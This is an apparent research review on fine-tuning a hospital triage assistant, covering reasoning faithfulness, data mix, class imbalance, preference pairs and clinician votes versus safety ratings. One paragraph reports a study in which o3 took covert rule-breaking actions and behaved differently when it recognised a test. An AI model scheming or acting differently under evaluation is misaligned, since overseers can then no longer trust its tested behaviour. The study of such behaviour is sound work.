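*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) audited HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and a general reasoning model. Both wrote much longer reasoning than most of the other open models in the study, but their faithfulness scores were no better than chance. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scored 0.53, the same as Med42-8B, another medical model. The audit concludes that the reasoning may be a justification written after the fact. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites older supporting evidence from Wadhwa and colleagues, who found that small models still benefited from reasoning examples when the text was shuffled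 or came after the answer.

Other experiments suggest that the reasoning does matter. Jiang and colleagues measured how strongly a model favoured an answer before it had written any reasoning. After training on reasoning examples, the average probability fell from 0.75 to 0.64, and the model settled on its answer later. The early preference should not have weakened if the reasoning had no effect on the answer. Le-Duc and colleagues replaced a model's marked regions and descriptions of brain scans with the doctors' versions, and its accuracy rose to 99%. Correct regions alone added only about two points. The model evidently used the descriptions, though a good description of a shrunken brain nearly states the diagnosis.

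Developers can try to prevent the problem when they generate examples. *Lingshu* (2025) told GPT-4o to reason as if it did not know the right answer, but the paper admits that this cannot guarantee faithful reasoning. A hospital can also test its own assistant by changing "does not rule a heart attack out" to "rules a heart attack out" in the assistant's reasoning about the chest-pain message, then letting it finish. If the advice stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably isn't producing it.

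### Fluent reasoning without the knowledge

Reasoning can also influence the answer even when it contains many mistakes. Jiang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write two solutions for each of 10,178 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate those solutions. They used another model to check individual reasoning steps for factual errors. Two clinical experts checked 450 steps without knowing which model had written them.

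| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (most common of 64 answers) | 74.7% | 84.1% | – |
| Steps with an error, according to the checking model | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps with an error, according to the first expert | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Steps with an error, according to the second expert | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

Filtering by the final answer would not have solved this. On questions that the model got right both before and after training, the share of faulty steps still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. The damage was greatest in steps where the model proposed or weighed possible diagnoses, where the share rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. The model used cautious words about as often as before, so its wording would not have warned a reader of the added errors.

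The exam gains came mostly from questions on which the right answer had already been the model's second choice. Training tipped the balance towards it. It also taught the model to explain itself like DeepSeek-V3.2, but the explanations called for many facts that the smaller model did not reliably know. A triage assistant trained this way might write:

> "Heart attack pain always spreads to the jaw. Yours has, so call emergency services now."

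The advice is right and would pass any check of the final answer, but the first sentence is false and could lead the assistant to reassure a later patient whose jaw does not hurt.

In the m1 project, missing knowledge also limited what longer reasoning could achieve. Of three models, the one that wrote the longest reasoning still failed because it lacked the knowledge of which larger artery a small one belonged to. Models told to think again sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one. *CLaw* (2025) found a similar dependence on knowledge in Chinese law, where models that recalled statutes accurately also tended to reason better about cases, although at least one model that recalled the law accurately still applied it badly.

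Accuracy doesn't always decline. The drop was smaller in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the share of faulty steps rose from 22.8% to 30.6%. Mistral-7B, a weaker model, made fewer errors after the training, and the error rate hardly changed on school science questions. A disproportionate share of the increase in errors came from the 4.3% of solutions for which Jiang and colleagues had shown DeepSeek-V3.2 the right answer and asked it to reason towards it. Without these solutions, the average increase on 500 questions fell from 16.0 to 11.8 percentage points.

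Nobody has repeated the experiment with reasoning written by clinicians. Their reasoning would contain fewer errors, but the experts found fairly few in DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning, and the student model still went wrong. Clinicians' reasoning could produce the same result if it relies on facts the assistant hasn't learned. The hospital could first train the assistant on medical text, as Kumar and colleagues did with automotive text, or supply reference passages with each question. Le-Duc and colleagues found that such passages raised ExGra-Med's accuracy from 60.4% to 64.8% but lowered MedGemma's from 59.4% to 56.7%.

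Examples can also teach a model to recover from a wrong first guess. Thapa and colleagues began about a quarter of the m23k examples with a wrong guess and an expression of doubt, followed by the correct reasoning. For triage, such an example might begin, "This could be reflux, but I'm not sure. Let me think again." When the researchers started the trained model's answers with wrong guesses, it scored 53.8%, compared with 45.3% for a model trained on the ordinary examples.

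### Dangers absent from the training data

Suppose none of the hospital's examples mentions carbon monoxide, and a patient writes: "My wife and I have both had headaches all weekend, and the dog is being sick. We feel better when we go out. Should I book an appointment?" An assistant that has only learned which complaints are urgent may treat this as a routine headache. An assistant that has also learned to consider what could kill the patient before the appointment is more likely to recognize the danger, provided it knows the signs of carbon monoxide poisoning.

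*VulnLLM-R* (2025) trained two versions of a model to find security holes, one on examples that included reasoning and one on examples that didn't. The version trained with reasoning had a particular advantage on types of security hole that were absent from the training data.

Developers can also write out the general rule and train a model to reason from it. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). A model is given a request and the relevant safety rules, and writes reasoning that applies them. Another model, also given the rules, filters out poor examples. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and run SFT on the reasoning and answers, so the model has to recall the rules. Next, they use reinforcement learning with a judge that is given the rules. People write the rules but none of the reasoning, so the method is much cheaper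 than having specialists write every example. Guan and colleagues report that it improved behaviour on kinds of request outside the training data.

Schoen and colleagues (2025) tested this more severely in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason from rules against deception, then gave it 26 tests unlike its training. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often recognised that it was being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition reduced covert actions, so the true improvement may be smaller.

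These experiments concern deception and harmful requests, where the model usually has the knowledge it needs and has to apply a rule. Recognizing a medical danger can also require a fact the model lacks. A rule to send possible poisonings to emergency care won't help the couple with headaches if the assistant doesn't identify poisoning as a possibility. The hospital should therefore leave some kinds of emergency out of the training data and use them for testing. If the assistant misses one, clinicians can ask it about the signs of that emergency to find out whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

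## How should common, confusing and rare cases be mixed?

A hospital must decide how many of its demonstrations, expert reasoning examples and preference pairs should cover emergencies, messages that are easy to misjudge, and routine complaints. Copying the real proportions may leave too few emergencies to learn from. But adding emergencies makes the assistant predict them more often, and a few hundred extra examples have left at least one model worse than before training.

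None of the experiments so far identifies a best mix for a medical assistant. The closest one, on infertility treatment, used a layered dataset but did not test the layers separately. The effect of changing the share of emergencies is easier to estimate, because simple arithmetic predicts most of it.

### When half of the training cases are emergencies

Suppose 1% of the hospital's real messages describe emergencies, but its developers make them 50% of the training data. Bayes' rule splits the log-odds of an emergency into two parts:

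$$\log\frac{P(E\mid x)}{P(R\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid E)}{P(x\mid R)} + \log\frac{P(E)}{P(R)}$$

Here *x* is the message, *E* stands for an emergency and *R* for a routine case. The first part measures how much more common the message is among emergencies than among routine cases. The second depends only on how common emergencies are. This second part is log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, for real messages and zero for the balanced training data. A model that learns the training data well will therefore overestimate the log-odds of an emergency by about 4.6 for real messages.

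The table shows the effect on a message that is ten times as common among emergencies as among routine cases:

| Emergencies in the training data | Shift in log-odds | Model's probability of an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in reality | 0 | 9% |
| 10% | +2.4 | 53% |
| 50% | +4.6 | 91% |

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) found almost exactly this shift in simulated patients. The study used logistic regression, a simple statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, on data in which 1% of patients had the event. Balancing the data made the models overestimate the log-odds by about 4.5 or more and didn't make them better at ranking patients by risk. Re-estimating a single number, the model's intercept, removed nearly all of the error.

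Balancing the data helped the models catch more events at the usual cut-off of 50%, but lowering the cut-off worked about as well. In real data on ovarian tumours, of which 20% were malignant, models trained without balancing caught about 30% of the malignant ones at the 50% cut-off. Balancing the data or lowering the cut-off to 19% each raised this to around 70%, but both also produced more false alarms.

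Logistic regression is much simpler than a language model, which might learn to recognise emergencies better by seeing more of them. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a 2026 study of deaths after heart surgery, cites work in which balancing seemed to improve how some machine learning methods ranked patients, but often made them predict too many events. A hospital can therefore safely assume that balancing will shift the probabilities, but it needs to test whether balancing brings any benefit.

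The shift also changes what a cut-off means. With balanced training data, a model's estimate of 50% corresponds to a real probability of 1%. An assistant that recommends an ambulance above 50% would therefore raise up to 99 false alarms for each real emergency among patients near the cut-off. A hospital might accept that ratio for a call back from a nurse, but probably not for ambulances.

### Resampling, loss weights and correction

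Developers can change the balance by resampling, which means repeating rare cases or dropping common ones. If 100 of 10,000 messages are emergencies, dropping routine messages until the two groups are equal would leave only 200 examples. Repeating the emergencies instead would keep every message, but each emergency would appear 99 times per pass and the model might memorise it.

Loss weights have a similar effect without the copies. Multiplying the loss on every emergency by 99 gives the two groups equal influence. *Adjusting Logit in Gaussian Form for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2023) warns that very large weights may make a model overfit the rare classes.

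A third option is to train on whatever mix is convenient and correct the result afterwards, here by subtracting 4.6 from the log-odds. *Class Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long Tailed Learning* (2026) explains that loss weights influence what a model learns, whereas a correction after training moves only its decision boundary. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey, recommends basing the correction on the class frequencies in the training data when developers know them. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that these frequencies may not match those the model has learned, and estimates the learned frequencies from the model's predictions instead.

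Combining methods can overcorrect. If the hospital repeated each emergency 99 times and also gave it a weight of 99, the log-odds would shift by 9.2. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested this on a set of images in which some classes were a hundred times as common as others. Adding a frequency adjustment to resampling raised accuracy on the rare classes from 18.2% to 31.4%, but lowered it on the common classes from 64.3% to 48.7%. Overall accuracy fell slightly.

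An assistant that writes free text produces no single number to correct, so the hospital could train it to write an urgency label before its advice and apply the correction to each label's probability. If the assistant reasons first, these probabilities depend on the reasoning it happens to write, so the hospital should average them over several attempts.

Counting examples can also misrepresent the mix, because the SFT loss adds up over tokens. If 50 emergencies have 400 tokens of expert reasoning each and 1,000 routine messages have 50-token answers, the emergencies make up 5% of the examples but 29% of the tokens.

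### Confusing cases change more than the balance

Subtracting 4.6 works only if the emergencies and routine messages in the training data resemble the real ones. Hard negatives break that condition.

Suppose half of all emergency messages mention pain in the chest and jaw, compared with 0.1% of routine messages. A real message that mentions both then has an 83% chance of being an emergency. Now suppose the hospital adds questions like the one about a father's heart attack to its training data, until 5% of the routine training messages mention both symptoms. A model that relied on those words alone would give the same message a 9% chance of being an emergency, even after correcting for the overall share of emergencies.

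A good model can tell from the rest of the message that the sender is well, but the hospital can't assume that its assistant will, especially after training on a small set. It can reduce the risk by including emergencies described in similar words alongside the harmless questions, so that the assistant still treats the symptoms as a warning sign.

### A layered dataset for infertility treatment

In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) deliberately mixed general, confusing and rare cases. They started with 8,201 patient records from one Chinese hospital and used 80% of them for SFT. Their model, OpenBioLLM-8B, learned to give the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, a treatment, a drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries and a starting dose. The answers came from the records, and a language model wrote the reasoning,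 guided by six cases whose reasoning two expert physicians had curated.

After SFT, the model chose common treatments too often. Liu and colleagues selected 1,678 cases for a second stage:

| Layer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rare or difficult treatments chosen for expert attention | 50 | 3% |
| Categories in which the SFT model made errors in more than 10% of cases | 628 | 37% |
| General cases with at least one wrong answer | 700 | 42% |
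| General cases with the right treatment and regimen | 300 | 18% |

The top layer had 25 cases of each of two treatments. One combined standard in vitro fertilisation (IVF) with ICSI, in which a technician injects a single sperm into an egg. The other was short-protocol IVF, which the researchers consider difficult even for specialists. Each set of 25 cases was 1.5% of the second-stage data, while the two treatments made up 1.9% and 8.2% of the original records. The top layer alone therefore did not raise either treatment's share of the data, though the other layers may have added cases.

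For DPO, Liu and colleagues used the answer based on the record as the chosen answer and the SFT model's own answer as the rejected one. For GRPO, the reward was a weighted sum of scores for the type of infertility (0.2), the treatment (0.3), the regimen (0.3) and the dose (0.2), and did not score the diagnosis. A dose within 25 units of the record earned full marks, and one within 50 units earned half. They also tried adding written guidelines to the SFT model's prompt.

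| | SFT | SFT with guidelines | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility | 92.57% | 90.83% | 92.20% | 92.57% |
| Treatment | 73.81% | 74.76% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
| Drug regimen | 63.70% | 59.44% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
| Average of these three | 76.69% | 75.01% | 76.04% | 77.14% |
| At least one correct diagnosis | 87.45% | 87.21% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
| All diagnoses correct | 16.08% | 16.09% | 4.63% | 20.32% |

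GRPO had the best average accuracy, but its lead over SFT was less than half a point. It also did best on diagnosis, which the reward did not score. DPO slightly improved the choice of treatment but lost more than half of the partly correct diagnoses.

Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly helps with rare and complex treatments, but the case counts, calculated here from the paper's percentages, point to a different conclusion. PGT-M is a treatment that includes testing embryos for a single-gene disease.

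| Treatment | Share of all records | Test cases | Correct after SFT | Correct after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IVF | 59.6% | 483 | 418 | 443 |
| Standard ICSI | 11.6% | 96 | 61 | 52 |
| Short-protocol IVF | 8.2% | 76 | 9 | 12 |
| PGT-M | 2.0% | 16 | 7 | 10 |
| IVF with ICSI | 1.9% | 16 | 1 | 0 |

GRPO got 22 more of the 821 test cases right. It gained 25 cases in standard IVF, by far the most common treatment, and lost a net three across the other ten treatments. Of the two treatments in the expert layer, short-protocol IVF improved slightly and IVF with ICSI fell to zero. PGT-M, which was about as rare but not in that layer, improved by three cases.

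These results cannot show whether the layers helped, because Liu and colleagues never removed one or compared their selection with a random sample of the same size. They also built the second-stage data from both training and test records and do not report keeping the final test cases out of it, so the scores for DPO and GRPO may be too high.

Clinicians compared answers to 100 cases without knowing the source of each answer. They picked the SFT model's answer as best in 51.2% of comparisons, the GRPO model's in 26.2% and an answer based on the original decision in 22.7%. They did not judge the DPO model's answers.

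### Why DPO may have lost the diagnoses

Liu and colleagues suggest that the two answers in each pair shared so much text that they diluted the preference signal. Likelihood displacement is another possible cause, because the SFT model had learned to write answers very similar to the chosen ones. This second explanation is an inference, since the paper does not report how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers changed.

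The rejected answers may also have been part of the problem. DPO makes a rejected answer less likely as a whole, including any correct parts. Most of the rejected answers probably contained a correct diagnosis, since the SFT model named at least one in 87% of test cases. In the 300 cases where the rejected answer had the right treatment and regimen, DPO made those correct decisions less likely too.

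Developers usually include cases that a model already handles well so that training preserves its existing abilities. This makes sense with SFT, but including them in DPO pairs like these can create mislabelled negatives, so a hospital should add these easy messages as demonstrations instead.

DPO did better in Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. Most of their rejected answers were definite errors, such as a wrong triage label or a wrong option from a medical exam. They trained two general models, and each cell gives the result for Llama 3 8B first and Mistral 7B second:

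| Task | Before | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions on diagnosis and treatment (accuracy) | 7%, 22% | 28%, 33% | 36%, 40% |
| Doctor or medical assistant? (F1) | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.58, 0.52 | 0.74, 0.66 |
| Urgent or not urgent? (F1) | 0.81, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.85 |
| Urinary infection or not? (F1) | 0.63, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.97 |

The two triage tasks used real patient messages to Stanford clinics, 1,300 of them for training, and are among the most relevant evidence for the hospital's assistant. DPO clearly helped with choosing who should reply, but it helped only one of the two models judge urgency. Savage and colleagues left out ambiguous messages, so the results are weak evidence about confusing cases. The contrast with the infertility study fits the idea that DPO needs rejected answers with a clear error, but doesn't prove it, because the infertility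 answers were also much longer and covered five decisions at once.

### Demonstrations or preference pairs?

A clinician who has time for 2,000 examples must also divide them between demonstrations and preference pairs. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) did more than 1,000 training runs to find the best division. They used 100 to 20,000 examples for each of four tasks: summarising, giving helpful answers, following instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

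With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger datasets, models improved as the share of preference pairs grew, often up to three pairs for every demonstration. On three of the tasks, models trained on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as models trained on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations hurt performance, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase, and 10,000 preference pairs did not reliably teach it to write out its steps in the required format. Using 1,000 of the 10,000 examples for SFT first largely solved the problem. Raghavendra and colleagues started from base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so a hospital that starts from an instruction-trained model may need fewer demonstrations to teach the format.

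The exact ratio seems to matter less than these results suggest. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, looked for every ratio that came close to the best one:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \bigl\{\, r : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\max_{r'} P(r') \,\bigr\}$$

For a developer willing to tolerate a 10% loss in the trained model's score, the acceptable shares of the budget spent on demonstrations covered 55–75% of the whole range on most tasks. The pattern was similar when GRPO replaced DPO.

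The recommended way to choose the share of demonstrations for a large model is to test a small one first. The developer trains a copy of the small model at each of five demonstration shares (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%), finds the range of shares that score within 5–10% of the best, and uses the midpoint of that range for the large model. Suppose the five scores are 40, 68, 70, 66 and 60. With a 10% tolerance, any score of at least 63 is acceptable, so the range runs from 25% to 75% and the midpoint is 50%. In tests on existing runs, this procedure kept the larger model within tolerance at least 94% of the time.

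Testing both 0% and 100% at the full budget would require a hospital to buy a full set of preference pairs and a full set of demonstrations, twice the examples it meant to pay for. Even a tolerance of 10% can be dangerous. If the best version recognises 95% of emergencies, that tolerance would accept a version that recognises 85.5%, nearly tripling the number of missed emergencies. Wang and colleagues based their analysis on budgets of at least 5,000 examples because results below that were erratic.

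Writing many rejected answers for the same few prompts is unlikely to be a good use of a small budget. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), DPO with 65 pairs from new prompts slightly improved a model that completed sonnets, while 325 pairs from 65 prompts brought no gain. The experiment was tiny, but Raghavendra and colleagues also got worse results in early trials when they used the same prompts for SFT and DPO, so they avoided doing so.

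### A small set can do harm

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared what the same money buys from human annotators and from a language model. They estimated $1.30 for a human preference pair and one or two cents for a generated one. They trained each model by SFT on the chosen answers and then by DPO on the pairs. With human pairs for summarising, Qwen2.5-7B got worse before it got better:

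| Human pairs | Cost | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The model needed about 6,000 pairs to recover its original performance. Banerjee and colleagues think training on a small set damaged an ability the model already had. The other two models could hardly summarise before training and did not show this drop. Qwen did better with a few hundred dollars' worth of generated pairs than with 12,000 human ones.

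Results may differ for specialist advice, because a small model is more reliable at comparing two summaries than at assessing chest pain. But a hospital with a few hundred clinician-labelled pairs should always compare the model it trains on them with the one it started from. Simply blending human and generated pairs is also unlikely to help much, since spending 95–99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs and the rest on generated ones almost never beat using the better source alone.

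### When hard cases damage ordinary ones

In specialist translation, training on a larger share of hard examples worked better. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) trained a model to use required technical terms and varied the share of hard examples while keeping the total number the same. Accuracy on the terms rose from 78.7% with no hard examples to 89.9% with only hard ones. Hard examples did not reduce general translation quality, which was also lowest in the version trained only on easy examples.

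*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT on a small number of very difficult examples lowered accuracy on both easy and hard questions. Easy examples improved performance on easy questions but hurt it on harder ones. With more data, the hard examples began to help with hard questions, so the amount of data may explain part of the conflict with the translation result.

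Model size matters too. Erfanian and colleagues found that training on gaps where convincing errors were possible made a three-billion-parameter code model less accurate on ordinary completions, but did not do so for the seven-billion-parameter version.

In reinforcement learning, training on the hardest problems can also make a small model perform worse. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used GRPO to train small models on mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. A 1.5B model did better on level 4 when it trained only on levels 1 to 3 than when it trained on everything. Training on a random sample of the same size gave worse results than training on everything, so the smaller number of problems does not explain the benefit. A 3B model also did better on level 4 without the hardest problems, but its score on level 1 fell from 75.8% to 70.9%.

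One possible reason is that GRPO gives more weight to a success when successes are rare. If a model solves a problem in four of eight attempts, each success has an advantage of +1. If it succeeds only once, that attempt has an advantage of about +2.6, even if it reached the right answer by luck. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on one problem at a time. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other tests, while many hard ones sharply reduced it. To get a high reward on a hard problem, the models had to move much further from their earlier behaviour.

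A triage assistant could be right by luck in the same way. If it almost never recognises carbon monoxide poisoning, its one correct answer might come from a rule such as "send everyone with a sick dog to hospital". It would be safer to introduce such cases with demonstrations of the right reasoning.

SFT can also go on too long. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict the effects of genetic variants. Its accuracy on familiar molecular networks rose from about 68% after one pass through the data to 90% after 16. On networks absent from the training data, accuracy peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and then fell to 68%.

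Fesser and colleagues also divided eight training passes between SFT and GRPO. One to three passes of SFT followed by GRPO gave the best results on unfamiliar cases, at about 78% for genetic variants, compared with 68–71% for SFT alone. A pass of GRPO takes more computing than a pass of SFT, so the runs did not use equal computing. They also measured only final answers, so they do not know whether the reasoning was sound.

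### Keeping ordinary cases in the training data

The usual protection against forgetting is replay, mixing earlier examples into the new training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying text from a model's original training greatly reduced forgetting. Some forgetting remained because a model has limited capacity. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affected how much the model forgot.

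Forgetting can also happen between SFT and DPO. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists an earlier study in which training with one and then the other lowered MMLU scores by about 2%. In another study, models often lost the ability to produce solutions they had found earlier in training. A triage assistant that learns the new emergencies could therefore start to mishandle common cases, such as a sprained ankle.

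The hospital doesn't have to replay every earlier example. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) studied models whose developers correct errors one after another, and tried to predict which earlier examples each correction would make the model forget. Replaying three small batches of those examples protected a model about as well as replaying six to fifteen batches of random ones. More replay consistently helped when developers fixed many errors in turn, but it made forgetting worse after a single correction, probably because the model overfitted the replayed examples.

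For the triage assistant, the most useful cases to replay are probably routine messages that resemble the new emergencies, such as jaw pain after a dental filling. The replayed cases should also include routine messages about other complaints, since nobody can predict every side effect of the training.

### Testing the mix

To learn what the extra emergencies and the extra confusing cases each contribute, the hospital could train four versions of the model on the same number of examples. The first would use the real proportions, the second a larger share of emergencies, the third a larger share of confusing cases, and the fourth a larger share of both. If the totals differed, a better result might come from more data.

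The hospital needs to test the versions on two sets of messages. A sample of real messages in their natural proportions shows how many false alarms staff would face. That sample contains too few emergencies to measure how often each version misses one, so the hospital also needs a separate set of emergency messages.

That collection has to be larger than those most studies use. A model that gets none of 16 cases right, as GRPO did for IVF with ICSI, could still have a true success rate of up to 17%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that an assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, the hospital would have to test it on about 300 emergencies and find no misses. If one message in a hundred is an emergency, finding 300 means searching about 30,000 real messages.

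## Is the answer that experts prefer the safer one?

When clinicians see a difference in safety between two answers, they nearly always choose the safer one. But often they see no difference and choose for other reasons, such as clarity or detail. Their votes are therefore a poor substitute for safety labels, although developers commonly use them to decide which answer in a preference pair is "chosen". Clinicians can also prefer the less accurate model. In infertility care, they preferred the SFT model's answers, although Liu and colleagues found that the GRPO model's decisions were slightly more accurate.

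### Votes and safety ratings from the same clinicians

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons from MOOVE, a platform on which clinicians evaluate language models. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries took part. In each comparison, they picked the better of two models' answers without knowing which model had written which. They also rated each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A negative rating meant that the answer could mislead or endanger a patient.

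For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers could check a clinician's vote against the same clinician's ratings. The table below is calculated from their figures. Each of the last two rows covers about 3,800 comparisons.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Both rated the same | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
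| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the chosen answer was no more harmless than the other in 46.0% of comparisons (the sum of the last two columns). In 19.8%, it had no advantage on any of the safety criteria.

The same figures can also be read as reassuring, because clinicians chose the answer rated safer 93% of the time when the two harmlessness ratings differed. Many of the ties may have been between two safe answers, in which case choosing the clearer one is fine. But a tie can also be between two dangerous answers, and a vote would still label one of them "chosen". The 93% may also overstate how often clinicians chose the safer answer, because a clinician who liked an answer may have rated it generously on everything, including harmlessness.

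Even 4% matters in training data. Among 2,000 preference pairs, the chosen answer would be the more harmful one in about 80. If several of those pairs concern the same rare emergency, they could outnumber the correct pairs for it.

### What predicts a vote

Elhassan and colleagues then tried to predict the votes from different features of the answers, using logistic regression. They measured the fit by McFadden's pseudo-*R*²:

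$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\log L_{\text{model}}}{\log L_{\text{chance}}}$$

*L* is the probability that a model assigns to all the observed votes, and the chance model gives each answer 50%. A pseudo-*R*² of 0 means no improvement on chance, and 1 means perfect prediction. Raising 0.5 to the power 1 − *R*² gives the typical (geometric mean) probability that the regression assigned to the answer the clinician chose.

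| Features | Pseudo-*R*² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer refuses or urges escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Ratings for accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, and ratings for clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

Length, clarity and completeness predicted votes slightly better than the safety ratings (accuracy and harmlessness) did. The paper reports this as shares of 51.6% and 48.3%, but the two groups overlap, so these are not separate portions of the vote. Their pseudo-*R*² values add up to 1.139, compared with 0.731 for all the features together. Adding length, clarity and completeness to the safety ratings improves the fit by 0.180, and adding the safety ratings to the others improves it by 0.143. Either group alone could supply the remaining 0.408, which is most of the predictive power.

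This overlap is natural, because an answer to the chest-pain message that doesn't mention calling an ambulance is both incomplete and unsafe. Completeness is therefore hardly the "surface" feature the paper calls it.

The study is much weaker as a comparison of models, because the models were tested on different cases. Clinicians found a failure of accuracy or harmlessness in 89.9% of answers about heart tracings, but in none of the 41 answers in general surgery. A model that received many heart tracings would look dangerous for that reason alone. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.61 between how much clinicians preferred a model and how often it failed on harmlessness, but the figures in its table give about −0.06, which is almost no relationship. The individual votes are better evidence, but nobody trained a model on them, so the study does not show how much harm such training would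 do.

### Length and style

Longer answers tended to win in MOOVE. Elhassan and colleagues also report that long answers failed on harmlessness 49.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for short ones. Those figures are hard to reconcile with their main table, where no model failed more than 18.0% of the time.

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect of length. The researchers collected 1,571 votes from clinicians who had asked 12 models their own medical questions. Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. But length no longer significantly predicted the votes once the researchers controlled for formatting and the model that wrote each answer. Bold text still made an answer more likely to win, and lists made it slightly less likely. Perhaps the models that write longer answers also write better ones.

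Clinicians explained 153 of their votes. They mentioned depth and detail in about a third of these explanations and accuracy in about a fifth. They spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair. Two answers of typical length contain roughly 1,300 words, so many clinicians can't have read both in full. Bold text may have helped answers win because it guides skimming readers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive but incorrect answers could win too often, and they did not collect separate safety ratings.

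A slight preference in the votes can become a stronger one in a model trained on them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models trained on general preference data. In a sample of those data, when only one of two answers used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to add jargon, vagueness, flattery, length or lists, and compared people's choices between the versions with the models' choices. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the jargon and vagueness tests. This does not prove that the skew in the data caused the models' preference. However, further training with added pairs, in which the rejected answer was the one with the added feature, reduced average disagreement with people across the five features from 39.4% to 32.5%.

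A hospital could make such pairs by padding a correct answer with repetition and marking the padded version as rejected.

### How unsafe advice becomes the chosen answer

Suppose three clinicians compare these invented answers to the chest-pain message:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Call emergency services now. This could be a heart attack. Do not drive yourself." | "**Possible causes:** Tightness with jaw pain can come from the heart, acid reflux or a strained muscle. Your age and diabetes raise the risk of heart disease. **What to do:** It eased when you sat down, so rest tonight and ask your doctor for a heart tracing tomorrow. **When to call for help:** The pain returns, or you feel faint." |
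| Harmlessness | +2 | −1 |
| Clarity | +1 | +2 |
| Completeness | 0 | +2 |
| Votes | 1 | 2 |

Answer B wins the majority vote, so it becomes the chosen answer. DPO would then raise the probability of B relative to A, and the assistant would learn to explain heart attacks well but advise patients to wait.

The hospital can catch this by having clinicians rate harmlessness separately, preferably before they vote, so that their general liking for an answer affects the ratings less. It can then require that the chosen answer is never the less safe one. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses a similar rule as a simple baseline, which chooses by the helpfulness label if both answers are harmless and by the harmlessness label otherwise.

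Elhassan and colleagues used a different rule to rank models. They reversed a vote whenever the clinician had rated the losing answer higher on either harmlessness or accuracy. In training pairs, this rule could make the more dangerous answer the preferred one if it was more accurate on a minor point. The hospital should compare harmlessness first.

Reversing the label alone could teach the model to prefer short, plain answers, so the hospital should also rewrite answer A in the style of answer B:

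> "**Possible causes:** Tightness with jaw pain can come from the heart, acid reflux or a strained muscle. Your age and diabetes raise the risk of heart disease. **What to do:** It eased when you sat down, but that does not rule out a heart attack, so call emergency services now. **While you wait:** Sit down, and do not drive yourself."

The two answers are now about equally long and differ mainly in their advice, as in Hu and colleagues' corrected X-ray reports. Training on such similar pairs still requires a safeguard against likelihood displacement.

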